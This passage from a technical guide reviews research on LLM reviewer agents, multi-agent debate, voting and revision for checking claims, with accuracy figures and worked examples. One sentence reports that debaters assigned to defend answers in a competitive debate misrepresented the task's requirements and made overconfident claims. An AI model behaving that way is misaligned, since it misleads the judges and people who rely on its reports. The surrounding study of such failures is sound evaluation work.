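| VitaminC, claims on slightly edited Wikipedia text | 250 | 76.8 | 85.3 | +8.5 (4.5 to 12.4) |
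| Composed, four Wikipedia claims that must all hold | 200 | 48.5 | 50.5 | +2.0 (0.8 to 3.5) |
| RAGTruth, model answers based on retrieved text | 500 | 63.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 (−0.2 to 4.2) |
| HaluEval, invented content in answers to questions | 250 | 82.4 | 82.9 | +0.5 (−1.9 to 2.9) |
| WiCE, single Wikipedia claims | 500 | 82.8 | 80.9 | −2.0 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| SciFact, scientific claims | 250 | 81.3 | 76.9 | −4.4 (−6.9 to −2.0) |

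These differences do not isolate the effect of debate, because the panel ran on a different model from the single agent. Ji calls this the study's largest limitation. A fair comparison would test the panel against a single GPT-5.5 Chat judge. Ji also tried a reasoning model as the single agent on three benchmarks. On VitaminC it scored 90.9%, well above the panel. But the published figures for this comparison are inconsistent. On WiCE the reasoning model scored 73.4% and the panel 80.9%, yet the paper reports the panel as 2.3 points behind.

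The analysis of changed labels, where the panel's label differed from the single agent's, has a similar problem. It includes 3,792 changes on RAGTruth, but 500 items in six orders make only 3,000 trials. Ji may have counted the agents' individual labels, but the paper does not explain the difference, so the results are only rough evidence. The panel was right in 54.3% of changes on RAGTruth, 50.2% on Composed and 29.6% on WiCE. The first two shares are close to chance, and most changes on WiCE did harm.

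The evidence on what happened inside the panel is more useful, since every agent there ran on the same model. Ji measured how far each second-round argument was in meaning from everything the agents had written in the first round, on a scale where 0 means no new content. The median across about 61,000 arguments was 0.068, which suggests that most second-round arguments restated the first round. However, the measure can miss an important correction, because changing one digit in a text barely changes its score.

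Much of the change in accuracy came from a shift in how readily the system accepted claims. On VitaminC, the single agent accepted 58% of the supported claims and the panel accepted 76%, while both rejected unsupported claims about equally well. On RAGTruth, the panel caught 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported claims but accepted 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones. Such a shift helps when the single agent was too strict or too lenient, but can do harm when it was neither.

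Better prompts didn't solve the problem either. Ji rewrote the agents' instructions in seven ways and tested them on 120 new items. The best version scored 59.2%, compared with 53.3% for the original. It fixed seven items, all of which the original panel had declined to decide. This gain was not statistically significant after correction for the seven attempts, though the same version did 5 points better than the original in a second test. Under every prompt, 49 of the 120 items stayed wrong, and in 40 of these the panel rejected a claim that the evidence supported.

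The agents also tended to be wrong on the same items. The advocate's and the domain expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that they always failed together. The skeptic was more independent, and its errors had a correlation of only 0.29 with the advocate's on WiCE. But any two agents could outvote it, and the two that usually did, the advocate and the domain expert, made mostly the same errors.

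### Choosing the evidence

A reviewer should have the raw data because it can't recover a fact that a summary left out, such as a fall in sales in July. A summary can also repeat the error under review, such as a fabricated lookup result, as if it were fact. A reviewer with few tool calls can't read a long recording in full, so it can use a summary to find the right part of the data, but it should base its verdict on the data itself.

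Lookup is enough to check a claim about a single value in the data. Code is better for claims about totals, averages or trends, since it can use every value and doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. The reviewer should also derive the figure by a different method from the author's where possible.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested a version of this idea on formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. Models wrote pairs of specifications for the same task. When both were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time if the model wrote both in one formal language, and 21.9% of the time if it used two. On a second benchmark, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%. Using two languages reduced the shared errors but left most of them in place.

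For claims about the wider world, the reviewer has to search for evidence. A system can fix that evidence before the debate or let the agents search again as they argue. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets them search again. One agent searches a Wikipedia collection and the other searches the live web, each taking the top three documents. Each agent then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In later rounds, each agent reads the other's answer and may rewrite its query. The debate ends early if the agents agree and both score well enough on how much of their answer the documents support and how directly it addresses the claim. Otherwise, a judge decides after three rounds.

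Tool-MAD tests its system on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets. On GPT-4o-mini, the system averaged 71.0%. MADKE, an earlier debate system that retrieves its evidence once at the start, averaged 68.0%, or 24 fewer correct answers out of 800. The 95% interval for Tool-MAD's score on each dataset is about six points either way, so this lead may be chance. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, the gap was much larger, 74.0% to 56.5%. But MADKE did worse than Llama alone, which suggests that it works poorly with that model. A single GPT-4o-mini agent with the Wikipedia collection scored 44.0%, but it had no web search, so it is not a matched control.

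Two further experiments with the same system help separate the causes. In one, the agents searched with the original claim in every round instead of rewriting their queries. Rewriting gained 2.0 and 2.5 points on two datasets, 1.0 on a third and nothing on the fourth, a total of 11 correct answers out of 800. In the other, Jeong and colleagues changed the evidence available to each agent:

| Evidence for the two agents | Average accuracy on the four datasets (%) |
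|---|---|
| None for either | 51.8 |
| Web search for one, none for the other | 55.1 |
| Wikipedia for one, none for the other | 61.1 |
| Web search for both | 62.9 |
| Wikipedia for both | 63.3 |
| Wikipedia for one, web search for the other | 71.0 |

When one agent already had Wikipedia, giving the other agent Wikipedia too added about 2 points, while giving it web search instead added about 10. All the agents ran on the same model, so the gain came from the evidence. In these experiments, adding a second source helped much more than having another agent search the same one.

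Renewed searching can still settle some cases. For a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott's runs batted in, the first queries found only figures for single seasons, but a rewritten query for his career total found it, 1,860. However, live evidence changes. On a claim about the police department in Fort Myers, the web agent found that the chief had recently died, which pointed to "refuted", while the older answer key had "supported". Fixed evidence avoids this problem and lets a builder repeat a test exactly. Gou and colleagues got much of this benefit by storing every query and its results. A builder who allows new searches should do the same, and should record the date to which each claim refers.

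### Choosing the model

Using a different model as the reviewer only partly avoids shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, which covered 71 models, and 42% of the time on the other, which covered 349. Random choice would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

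A model judging another model's work accepts a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

Part of this agreement comes from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. To allow for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' behaviour to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored each pair on a scale where 0 means no more shared wrong answers than expected by chance. Pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167, while pairs that wrote least alike averaged 0.086, about half as much but still above chance.

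Tieman and Markou measured how alike two models were by how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their answers to open questions together, after adjusting for the mix of characters. The more common measure, similarity of meaning, did not separate the groups, which averaged 0.141 and 0.139. This is a reason not to choose a reviewer just because its answers sound different. But the link they found is fairly weak, and they did not test whether pairing dissimilar models makes a better system.

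In an exploratory check, Ding also found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, though the effect was clear only for the smaller models. A builder can reasonably prefer a reviewer from another company, but should measure how much the two models' errors overlap on the task. The reviewer also needs to be accurate, since a weak one may make different mistakes just because it makes more of them. No choice of model makes up for missing evidence, because two different models that read the same faulty summary can both repeat its error.

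### Showing the author's reasoning

A reviewer that sees the author's reasoning knows which figures and formula lie behind a claim, so it can test each step. If it sees only an average price, it can find that the number is wrong but not that the author forgot to weight it by units sold. However, a reviewer that sees the reasoning may adopt the author's approach along with its mistakes. Elasky and colleagues saw a similar effect, in which judges checked less for themselves after a critic had spoken.

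Ji's study has evidence on both sides of the independence question. On WiCE, the panel scored 83.6% when its agents saw the full history of earlier rounds and 78.8% when that history was hidden. This 4.8-point gain was larger than any Ji got from hiding the agents' identities or changing how random their answers were. But the agents were peers judging the same claim, not reviewers checking an author's work, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the difference.

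The first speaker also tended to pull the panel towards the verdict its role favoured, so panels that began with the skeptic rejected more claims. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending only on the speaking order. The agents' confidence changed little after discussion and was a poor guide to whether they were right.

A sensible compromise is to give the reviewer the claim and the source data first, and show it the author's reasoning only after it has worked out and recorded its own result. The reviewer can then use the reasoning to find where the two results diverge. Ji did not test this arrangement, and it takes extra tool calls, so a builder might reserve it for the claims on which the final answer depends.

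### Signs that a reviewer lacks independent evidence

Each "verified" or "contradicted" verdict should rest on a value or passage that the reviewer fetched, or on a calculation it ran on the source data. If the only support is a sentence from the analyst's report, the reviewer has repeated the claim without checking it. The easiest way to spot this is to read the record of tool calls, though the record won't always show whether the reviewer ignored a result.

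A builder can test whether a reviewer relies on the source data by changing the data and leaving the report the same. If the report says sales fell in July, the builder can change July's figure in a copy of the sales table from 96 to 126, so that sales rose. A reviewer that relies on the table should then change its verdict from "verified" to "contradicted". If the verdict stays the same, the reviewer probably took it from the report.

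A sample of claims with known answers can reveal whether the analyst and reviewer make the same errors. The reviewer should judge these claims from the source data without seeing the analyst's verdicts. Suppose the analyst is wrong on 20 of 100 claims and the reviewer on 25. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 5. An overlap of 15 would be a warning that the reviewer is not independent enough, although some overlap above 5 is normal because hard claims mislead most models. Running a third model on the same sample shows how much of the overlap comes from the difficulty of the claims.

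When a review changes answers, it also helps to count how many end up right. On yes-or-no questions, if only half do, the review has corrected as many answers as it has made wrong. If a new prompt makes the reviewer reject more false claims and also more true ones, it has probably become stricter without getting better at telling them apart. The builder should then look for a new source of evidence before trying another prompt.

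## Turning verdicts into a final answer

Once the reviewers have labelled the claims, the system has to settle on one answer. It can count votes, let a single sceptical reviewer block an answer, ask a synthesizer agent to weigh the verified claims, or send a flagged answer back for revision. Each rule corrects some mistakes and introduces others, so a builder has to count both.

### Votes, vetoes and synthesizers

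Voting rules differ in how much agreement they require. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares thresholds of half the agents (majority), 66% (supermajority) and all of them (unanimity). Under unanimity, any one reviewer can block an answer.

To illustrate the consequences of this choice, suppose three reviewers each flag 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and make their mistakes independently.

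| Rule | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 40% |
| At least two of three must approve | 2.8% | 35.2% |
| All three must approve | 27.1% | 6.4% |

The veto rejects most wrong answers but also more than a quarter of the right ones. It suits cases where accepting a wrong answer does far more damage than rejecting a right one. If the three reviewers always made the same errors, every row would match the first.

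*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system for finding mathematical proofs. In three of twelve events, a verifier running on Gemini approved a supposed solution to an open problem, in terms such as "mathematically rigorous", and a verifier running on GPT rejected it. With only the Gemini verifier, the system would have announced a false result three times. But any rule stricter than accepting an answer on one approval would have prevented this, so the case supports using a second, different model more than it supports a veto.

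A veto can also be weaker than it sounds. Ji gave the panel's skeptic a veto, but it applied only when no two agents agreed. With three agents and two labels, that can happen only if at least one agent declines to choose a label.

Voting also gives a poor reviewer as much weight as a good one. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) compared ways of combining automatic checks on 26 layout tasks. Majority voting was the best method on eight tasks and second best on nine others. On four tasks, the checks recognised fewer than a third of the good layouts on average, and majority voting came last or second to last.

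In larger systems, each group of reviewers can pass on its vote count and leave the decision to the top level, as *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests. Suppose nine reviewers in three groups vote 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 0 to 3 on whether to approve an answer. If each group reports only its decision, the answer passes by two groups to one, although only four of the nine reviewers approved it.

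A synthesizer can choose an answer that most agents did not give, as Trirat and colleagues' synthesizer can when the reviewers ignored the suggested method. A simpler version is a vote in which each copy of an answer counts for more if a judge ranked it highly. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) tested this on sets of eight candidate answers. This weighted vote scored about 71%, roughly 7 points more than a majority vote on the same candidates. But on questions where more than five of the eight candidates were correct, letting the judge select the answer lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

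### Why discussion alone does not beat a vote

The agents can also discuss the question before applying any of these rules. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that under certain conditions discussion cannot be expected to help, because the agents have no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

In their model, each agent draws its answers from an urn of coloured balls. Suppose five identical agents each start with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. To answer, an agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each. On average three of the five answers are right, so the urn goes from 6 right balls in 10 to 9 in 15, which is still 60%. If all five are right, the share rises to 11 in 15, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 6 in 15. Across many questions,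 the gains and losses cancel out.

The formal version is short. Let S be the number of balls in an agent's urn and p the share for the right answer, so that the urn holds pS right balls. The agent reads n answers, of which c are right. Its new share is

p′ = (pS + c) / (S + n).

Each answer is right with a probability equal to its author's share. If the average share among the agents it reads equals its own, then the expected value of c is pn, and so

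E[p′] = (pS + pn) / (S + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Identical agents that all read one another always meet this condition. Agents arranged in a line that read only their neighbours may not, because their shares can diverge.

The theorem is about each agent's belief, so a vote can still do better than any single agent. In the urn example, each agent is right 60% of the time, and a majority of five independent answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of discussion, the majority would be right only 67.5% of the time, because the same first-round answers shifted all five urns together. The small loss depends on these invented figures, but it shows why a vote gains more from independent answers than from answers that influenced one another. Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely single answer.

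Choi and colleagues compared the theorem with real discussions by measuring the average accuracy of five agents in each round. They describe the results as essentially flat, which is fair for some tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, accuracy on a test of everyday inference went from 79.0% to 78.7% over the five reported rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The theorem doesn't predict a steady loss of that size, so in that test the discussion did some harm that the urn model leaves out.

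The model also ignores arguments, since its agents only count answers. An agent that could recognise a sound argument would give right answers more weight than wrong ones, and its belief would drift towards the truth. Choi and colleagues simulated a perfect signal for this by using the answer key to stop agents from changing a right answer. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary debate. They then replaced the answer key with the majority's answer, which agents kept or sometimes copied. This did better than ordinary debate, but its best average over seven benchmarks was 76.3%, just under the 76.9% the same agents scored by voting without discussion.

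Other theoretical results also depend on a signal that favours the correct answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses both the martingale result and a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that debate can beat the initial vote if, among other conditions, some response strongly fits the correct idea. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected accuracy rises if agents weight answers by a confidence score that increases with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets the same effect by training agents to favour the truth in their private criticism.

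All of these results depend on a signal that exists in practice, and stated confidence is a doubtful one. In Ji's panel, verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, less often than those with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7. A lookup or a program run on the source data is a better signal because its result doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

### Recoverable headroom

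Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, take the martingale result as a neutral baseline and ask what a debate has to add to beat a vote. They start from the answers that the agents give independently, before any discussion. For each question there are three possibilities:

- The majority is right.
- The majority is wrong, but at least one agent gave the right answer. Zhao and colleagues call the share of such questions recoverable headroom.
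- No agent gave the right answer.

A final rule, such as debate followed by a vote, can gain on the last two groups and lose on the first. Its recovery rate is the share of headroom questions that it gets right. Its rate of new correctness is the share it gets right when no agent had the answer at the start. Its damage rate is the share of questions the majority had right and the final rule gets wrong. The gain over the vote is then

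gain = headroom × recovery + no correct proposal × new correctness − vote correct × damage.

This is an exact identity, since every question belongs to one of the three groups. An invented example shows how much depends on damage. Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, the headroom is 12%, and no agent has the right answer on the remaining 18%. The final rule recovers half of the headroom questions, finds a new right answer on 5% of the last group, and damages 4% of the answers that were right:

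0.12 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.05 − 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.060 + 0.009 − 0.028 = 0.041.

The rule gains 4.1 points. If the damage rate is 10%, the rule still rescues as many answers, but the loss from damage is 7.0 points and the net change is −0.1 points. Damage has such a large effect because it applies to the largest group of questions.

Zhao and colleagues measured these quantities on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, with four agents debating for five rounds. To get agents that make different mistakes, they made small random changes to a model's weights and selected four variants whose answers covered as many questions as possible. The table shows counts, converted from their percentages, for one method that selects agents without an answer key. They selected the agents using competition mathematics problems and tested them on 300 questions from five subjects, including chemistry, accounting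 and medicine.

| Questions out of 300 | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| First vote right | 217 | 166 |
| Vote wrong, right answer available | 35 | 44 |
| No agent right | 48 | 90 |
| Recovered | 16 | 16 |
| Newly correct | 2 | 2 |
| Damaged | 6 | 9 |
| Right at the end | 229 | 175 |

In both cases, nearly all the improvement came from answers that some agent had proposed at the start, and the debate almost never found a new right answer. The counts are small, so a handful of different answers would noticeably change the gains of 4 and 3 points.

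Across five benchmarks and four ways of choosing agents on Qwen3-4B, a vote on the agents' first answers averaged 76.1%. Adding a judge to break ties gave 76.5%, and applying the same rule after three rounds of debate gave 78.5%. The debate itself therefore added about 2 points, more than the neutral baseline would suggest. Selecting complementary agents also helped. In five repeated runs, the two selection methods beat ordinary debate by 1.1 and 1.5 points on Qwen3-4B and by 1.0 and 2.0 points on OLMo-3-7B. The confidence intervals for these gains exclude zero, some only just, but they reflect variation between runs and not the choice of test questions.

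Discussion also reduced the headroom, on average from 7.9% of questions before the debate to 1.1% after five rounds, while the share of unanimous answers rose from 66% to 96%. The agents came to agree on some of the minority answers and abandoned others. A builder should therefore save the agents' first answers and check the ones that disagree before the debate starts.

Headroom doesn't guarantee a gain either. On a mathematics benchmark with OLMo-3-7B, each of the four groups had between 3.3 and 6.3 points of headroom, but all four finished between 0.3 and 1.7 points below their first vote. Zhao and colleagues also report that groups with more headroom gained more, with a correlation of 0.77 on Qwen3-4B and 0.55 on OLMo-3-7B. Part of that correlation comes from the calculation itself, because they compute both headroom and gain by subtracting the accuracy of the same first vote.

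The same accounting applies to a synthesizer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) presents AgentAuditor, which examines the agents' reasoning instead of counting answers. On a competition mathematics test, it recovered 81.8% of the cases where a minority was right and kept 91.7% of those where the majority was right. Leaving aside correct answers that no agent proposed, it beats a vote on that test only if there is more than one case where a minority is right for every ten where the majority is right. On school mathematics, it recovered 65.4% and kept 97.3%, so about one for every 24 would be enough.

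### When verification evidence helps

Zhao and colleagues model the final step by giving each candidate answer a score, which is the sum of the model's initial leaning, the number of agents who gave the answer, and a weight for the evidence in its favour. They call this Latent Verification Debate. The urn model had no evidence weight, and two conditions determine whether including one helps.

Evidence raises the right answer's share of the total score if it favours that answer more strongly than the current scores do. Suppose one agent gives the right answer, A, three give B, and the initial leaning is negligible. A then has 25% of the total. Evidence worth 2 for A and 1 for B gives two-thirds of its weight to A, so A's share rises to 3 out of 7, or 43%, but B still wins by 4 to 3. To change the outcome, the evidence must also favour A over B by more than B's lead, which is 2 here. Evidence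 worth 3.5 for A and 1 for B would make A win by 4.5 to 4.

By the same reasoning, moderately good evidence can hurt a strong group. If the right answer already has 90% of the total, evidence that splits 80 to 20 in its favour lowers that share, because the model adds evidence in the same way as votes. Under Bayes' rule, a finding that is independent of what the agents already know, and four times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong, would raise 90% to about 97%. Which description fits a real system depends on whether the reviewer adds new information or gives another opinion on the same material.

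Zhao and colleagues tested whether evidence affects the final choice, using 50 saved debates for each combination of two models and two benchmarks, GPQA and the five-subject test. In each debate, the first proposals included at least one right and one wrong answer. The researchers kept the proposals fixed and changed only the messages that one agent received. The agents were right 32.5% of the time with three neutral messages and 65.5% with three messages supporting the right answer. The gains on the two benchmarks were 56 and 58 points for OLMo-3-7B but only 14 and 4 for Qwen3-4B.

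Part of this effect may be copying, since the messages supported the right answer. A stricter test removed every stated answer from the agents' reasoning and compared correct reasoning with wrong reasoning of the same length. Correct reasoning moved both models towards the right answer, and it helped more than wrong reasoning hurt. This is some evidence that the models respond to the quality of an argument. However, these agents were usually wrong when given neutral messages, so they may also have had more room to move towards the right answer than away from it.

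The evidence weights are quantities in a theoretical model, and nobody has observed them inside a language model. Zhao and colleagues estimated them indirectly, by asking how many short supporting messages would have the same effect as one real message from an agent with the right answer. The median was about two on GPQA and more than three, the largest number they tested, on the other benchmark. They present these figures as a measure of an effect and don't claim that the language model keeps such a count. The theory explains what evidence has to achieve, but a builder can't use it to predict how much weight a particular verdict will carry.

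The quality of the check also limits the final answer. *DIANOIA* (2026), a paper on multi-agent reasoning, distinguishes three kinds of task: those where a program can test an answer completely, such as code with a full set of tests; mathematics, where the available checks settle only part of the question; and open tasks with no outside check. A synthesizer for open tasks has little to go on besides the agents' own opinions.

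### Revision and false alarms

Choosing among existing answers helps only if one of them is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open reasoning models answer each of 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, and in the rest the system would have needed a new answer.

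Ma and Zhang then generated eight more responses per question and replaced the majority's answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. They call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. More reasoning by the same model almost never changed the answer. When the model wrote programs and the researchers ran them, a threshold of five out of eight gave 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases, and a threshold of six gave 2.6 rescues and no regressions. They caution that they did not establish that running the programs caused the improvement. At the strictest threshold, the programs changed the answer on only eight different questions, so the absence of regressions there proves little.

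Most reviewers have no such agreement rule. They flag an answer, and the agent that wrote it tries again. In another invented example, a reviewer checks two agents, one that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time. It flags 60% of each agent's wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Revision fixes half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils 30% of the flagged right ones.

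| Per 100 answers | 70% accurate agent | 95% accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 18 | 3 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 9 | 1.5 |
| Right answers flagged | 7 | 9.5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 2.1 | 2.85 |
| Right after revision | 76.9 | 93.7 |

The weaker agent gains 6.9 points and the stronger one loses 1.3. The reviewer has the same error rates in both cases, but the stronger agent makes so few errors that most of the flags are false alarms. At these rates, revision stops improving accuracy once the agent is right about 91% of the time. The same reviewer that helped last year's model can therefore make this year's less accurate.

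### When to revise, abstain or ask a person

The break-even point is easier to use if it refers to the flagged answers alone. Revision raises accuracy if

share of flagged answers that are wrong > spoil rate / (fix rate + spoil rate).

In the example, revision is worthwhile when more than 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, of the flagged answers are wrong. For the weaker agent, 18 of the 25 flagged answers are wrong, or 72%, so revision is worthwhile. For the stronger agent, 3 of 12.5 are wrong, or 24%, so it's better to leave the answers alone. A builder can estimate all three rates from a sample with known answers, but should repeat the measurement whenever the agent, the reviewer or the kind of question changes.

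A system can reduce the spoil rate by keeping the original answer and accepting the revision only if a new check supports it. The next step should also depend on the verdict. If the verdict is "contradicted" and the reviewer attaches the value it found, the author can use that value to correct the claim. In the sales report, the claim that July did no lasting harm should go back with the figures for June and December. An "unverified" verdict gives the author no new information, so another attempt will probably produce a different guess. The author should instead weaken or remove the claim that the price rise caused the fall.

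Withholding an answer makes sense when a wrong answer does much more harm than a right one does good. If the system withholds every answer from the stronger agent that the reviewer flags, it gives up 9.5 right answers to avoid 3 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. The weaker agent's revised answers are still wrong 44% of the time, so the threshold for withholding them is only about 1.25 times. Many benchmarks, including Ji's main tests, count an abstention as a mistake, so a system tuned on them will learn to guess.

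A person is worth consulting if they have evidence that the system lacks, such as a sales manager who knows whether a large customer left in July. Checking the weaker agent's flagged answers, the person would find 18 errors in 25 checks, or one error per 1.4 checks. For the stronger agent, they would need about four checks per error. The reviewer would still miss 12 of the weaker agent's errors and 2 of the stronger agent's, so the person should also check a random sample of the answers that the reviewer didn't flag.

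Reviewing every answer isn't necessary either. Ji trained a small program to predict, from the first verdicts, where further debate would do harm. On WiCE, where the full panel had scored below the single agent, debating only the 5% of items that the program selected gave a score 0.6 points above the single agent's. In a separate live test, debating only selected items used 24% to 45% fewer tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy, though with 50 items per dataset the test could have missed a moderate loss.

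## Testing whether the reviewer reduces errors

The rates in these calculations, such as how often a reviewer flags a correct answer, have to be measured in an experiment. An easy mistake is to compare a system that has a reviewer with a single agent that writes one answer. The first system reads more, writes more and often has better tools, any of which could raise its score.

### What to compare

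A fair test needs at least four systems that run on the same model and answer the same questions.

| System | Tools | Tokens per question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | Lookup and code | Few | Starting accuracy |
| One agent, many answers and a vote | Lookup and code | Same as the full system | The value of extra computation |
| Author and reviewer, with no tools for the reviewer | Lookup and code for the author only | Same as the full system | The value of a second opinion |
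| Author and reviewer (the full system) | Lookup and code for both | The full system's budget | The value of checking against the data |

Voting over repeated answers from one model is called self-consistency. A builder sets the number of answers by measuring how many tokens the full system uses. If it uses 30,000 tokens per question and a single answer takes 2,000, the control gets 15 answers. If the full system doesn't beat this vote, the tokens would be better used for more attempts. If it beats the vote but does no better than the author with a reviewer that has no tools, the gain came from the second opinion and not from access to the data.

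Voting only works when answers can match, and no two drafts of a written report will match. For reports, the control can be an author that rechecks its own draft with the same tools and budget. The control should always have the tools, which the main baselines for TS-Debate lacked.

The test should run on the model the builder intends to use, because a reviewer that helps a weak model can make a strong one less accurate. Every system being compared should also use the same model, unlike in Ji's comparison, where the models differed.

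### Counting what changed

Both systems answer the same questions, so only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose the system with a reviewer gets six more questions right than the control. The table shows three ways this could happen and, for each, the probability of a gap of at least six in either direction if the reviewer made no difference.

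| Answers fixed | Answers spoiled | Net gain | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 3% |
| 11 | 5 | 6 | 21% |
| 33 | 27 | 6 | 52% |

This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, whose null hypothesis is that each changed answer is equally likely to be a correction or a new error. The net gain is the same in every row, but only the first row is good evidence that the reviewer helps. In the last row, the reviewer changes many answers almost at random. Reporting only the two accuracy scores hides this difference.

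Detecting a small gain takes many questions. If a reviewer fixes 5 answers in every 100 and spoils 2, a test needs about 600 questions to have an 80% chance of finding a significant gain at the usual 5% level. Running 100 questions six times is no substitute, because the repeats measure how much the model's answers vary from run to run, not how the system would do on new questions. The builder should also choose prompts and thresholds on a separate set of questions, since the best of many attempts on the test set will look better than it is.

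### Debate against a vote with the same budget

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this design. Its main task is to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contains a mistake. The responses are mathematics problems written to a specification, checks of claims against evidence, and judgements about whether a question has an answer.

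In ColMAD, two different models first judge the response separately. If they agree, the system accepts their verdict. If they disagree, they debate, and each must support its points with quotations. A program compares these word for word with the text. The models are instructed to look for weaknesses in their own claims, add evidence the other has missed and accept correct points. One of the two then acts as judge. The quotation check can expose invented evidence, but a real quotation may still not support the claim.

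Chen and colleagues measured the results with the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises a missed error more than a false alarm. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0 and Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 77.3. Together in ColMAD, they scored 83.5 or 83.1, depending on which was the judge. ColMAD still led when each single model used about as many tokens by answering repeatedly and voting, and when the vote drew on up to 28 answers from the two models. Neither extra computation nor simply using two models therefore explains the gain.

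The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking quotations, because ColMAD also changes the instructions. The F2 score also partly hides false alarms, because it gives more weight to missed errors. Chen and colleagues also report F1, which weights the two more evenly, and both scores together determine how many of each there were. The table shows the results of this calculation for a single run with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

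| Per 100 faulty responses | Caught by GPT-4o-mini alone | False alarms | Caught by ColMAD | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 98 | 51 | 100 | 55 |
| Claims checked against evidence | 88 | 45 | 94 | 56 |
| Whether a question has an answer | 78 | 45 | 90 | 48 |

The debate clearly helped on the last task, where it caught about eleven more errors and raised three more false alarms. On claims checked against evidence, it caught six more errors but raised twelve more false alarms. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least twice as bad as investigating a false alarm.

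The choice of partner also mattered. When GPT-4o-mini debated with Mistral-Small, which scored 62.4 alone, the pair scored 79.4, 1.5 points below GPT-4o-mini alone. Llama gained 2.5 points from debating with Mistral-Small. On school mathematics, two small models in ColMAD scored between 90.0% and 90.6%, while the better of the two scored between 90.4% and 91.4% by voting. On 30 harder competition problems, ColMAD solved six and the vote solved four, a difference too small to interpret.

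A competitive version, in which each debater had to defend an assigned answer, did much worse. With GPT-4o-mini as judge and Llama as its opponent, this version scored 62.1, almost 19 points below GPT-4o-mini alone. The debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. Chen and colleagues also prove that competition alone cannot guarantee any improvement, because the debaters may settle into arguments that give the judge no information. Their proof concerns the worst case, and they note that competitive debate has been informative in other experiments.

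### Fact-checking with two sides

In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found a way to make competitive debate work. In their DebateCV system, one agent argues that a claim is true and another argues that it is false, using the same evidence. A moderator summarises each round, decides whether to continue and gives the verdict. The researchers tested the system on 500 real claims from fact-checking organisations. Each claim could be supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or subject to conflicting evidence.

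Without special training, the debate was usually less accurate than a single call to the moderator's model. He and colleagues compared the two using four models and three sets of evidence, and the debate did worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B and one set of retrieved evidence, the debate scored 53.8% and the single call scored 62.4%. The moderator often avoided choosing a side, wrongly answering "not enough evidence" 25% of the time. It was right on 69% of the claims it settled after one round but only 31% of those that took three, though the claims that took longer were probably harder.

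He and colleagues then trained the moderator on debates about 3,068 other claims. When the moderator had reached the wrong verdict, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of how the debate supported the right one. Training raised accuracy from 53.8% to 72.8% and cut the wrong "not enough evidence" verdicts to 0.4%. The fairest comparison is with HerO, a single agent that He and colleagues ran on the same model after training on the same claims. HerO scored 70.2%, which is 2.6 points lower than the debate, or 13 claims in 500. With another set of retrieved evidence, the difference was 5.8 points.

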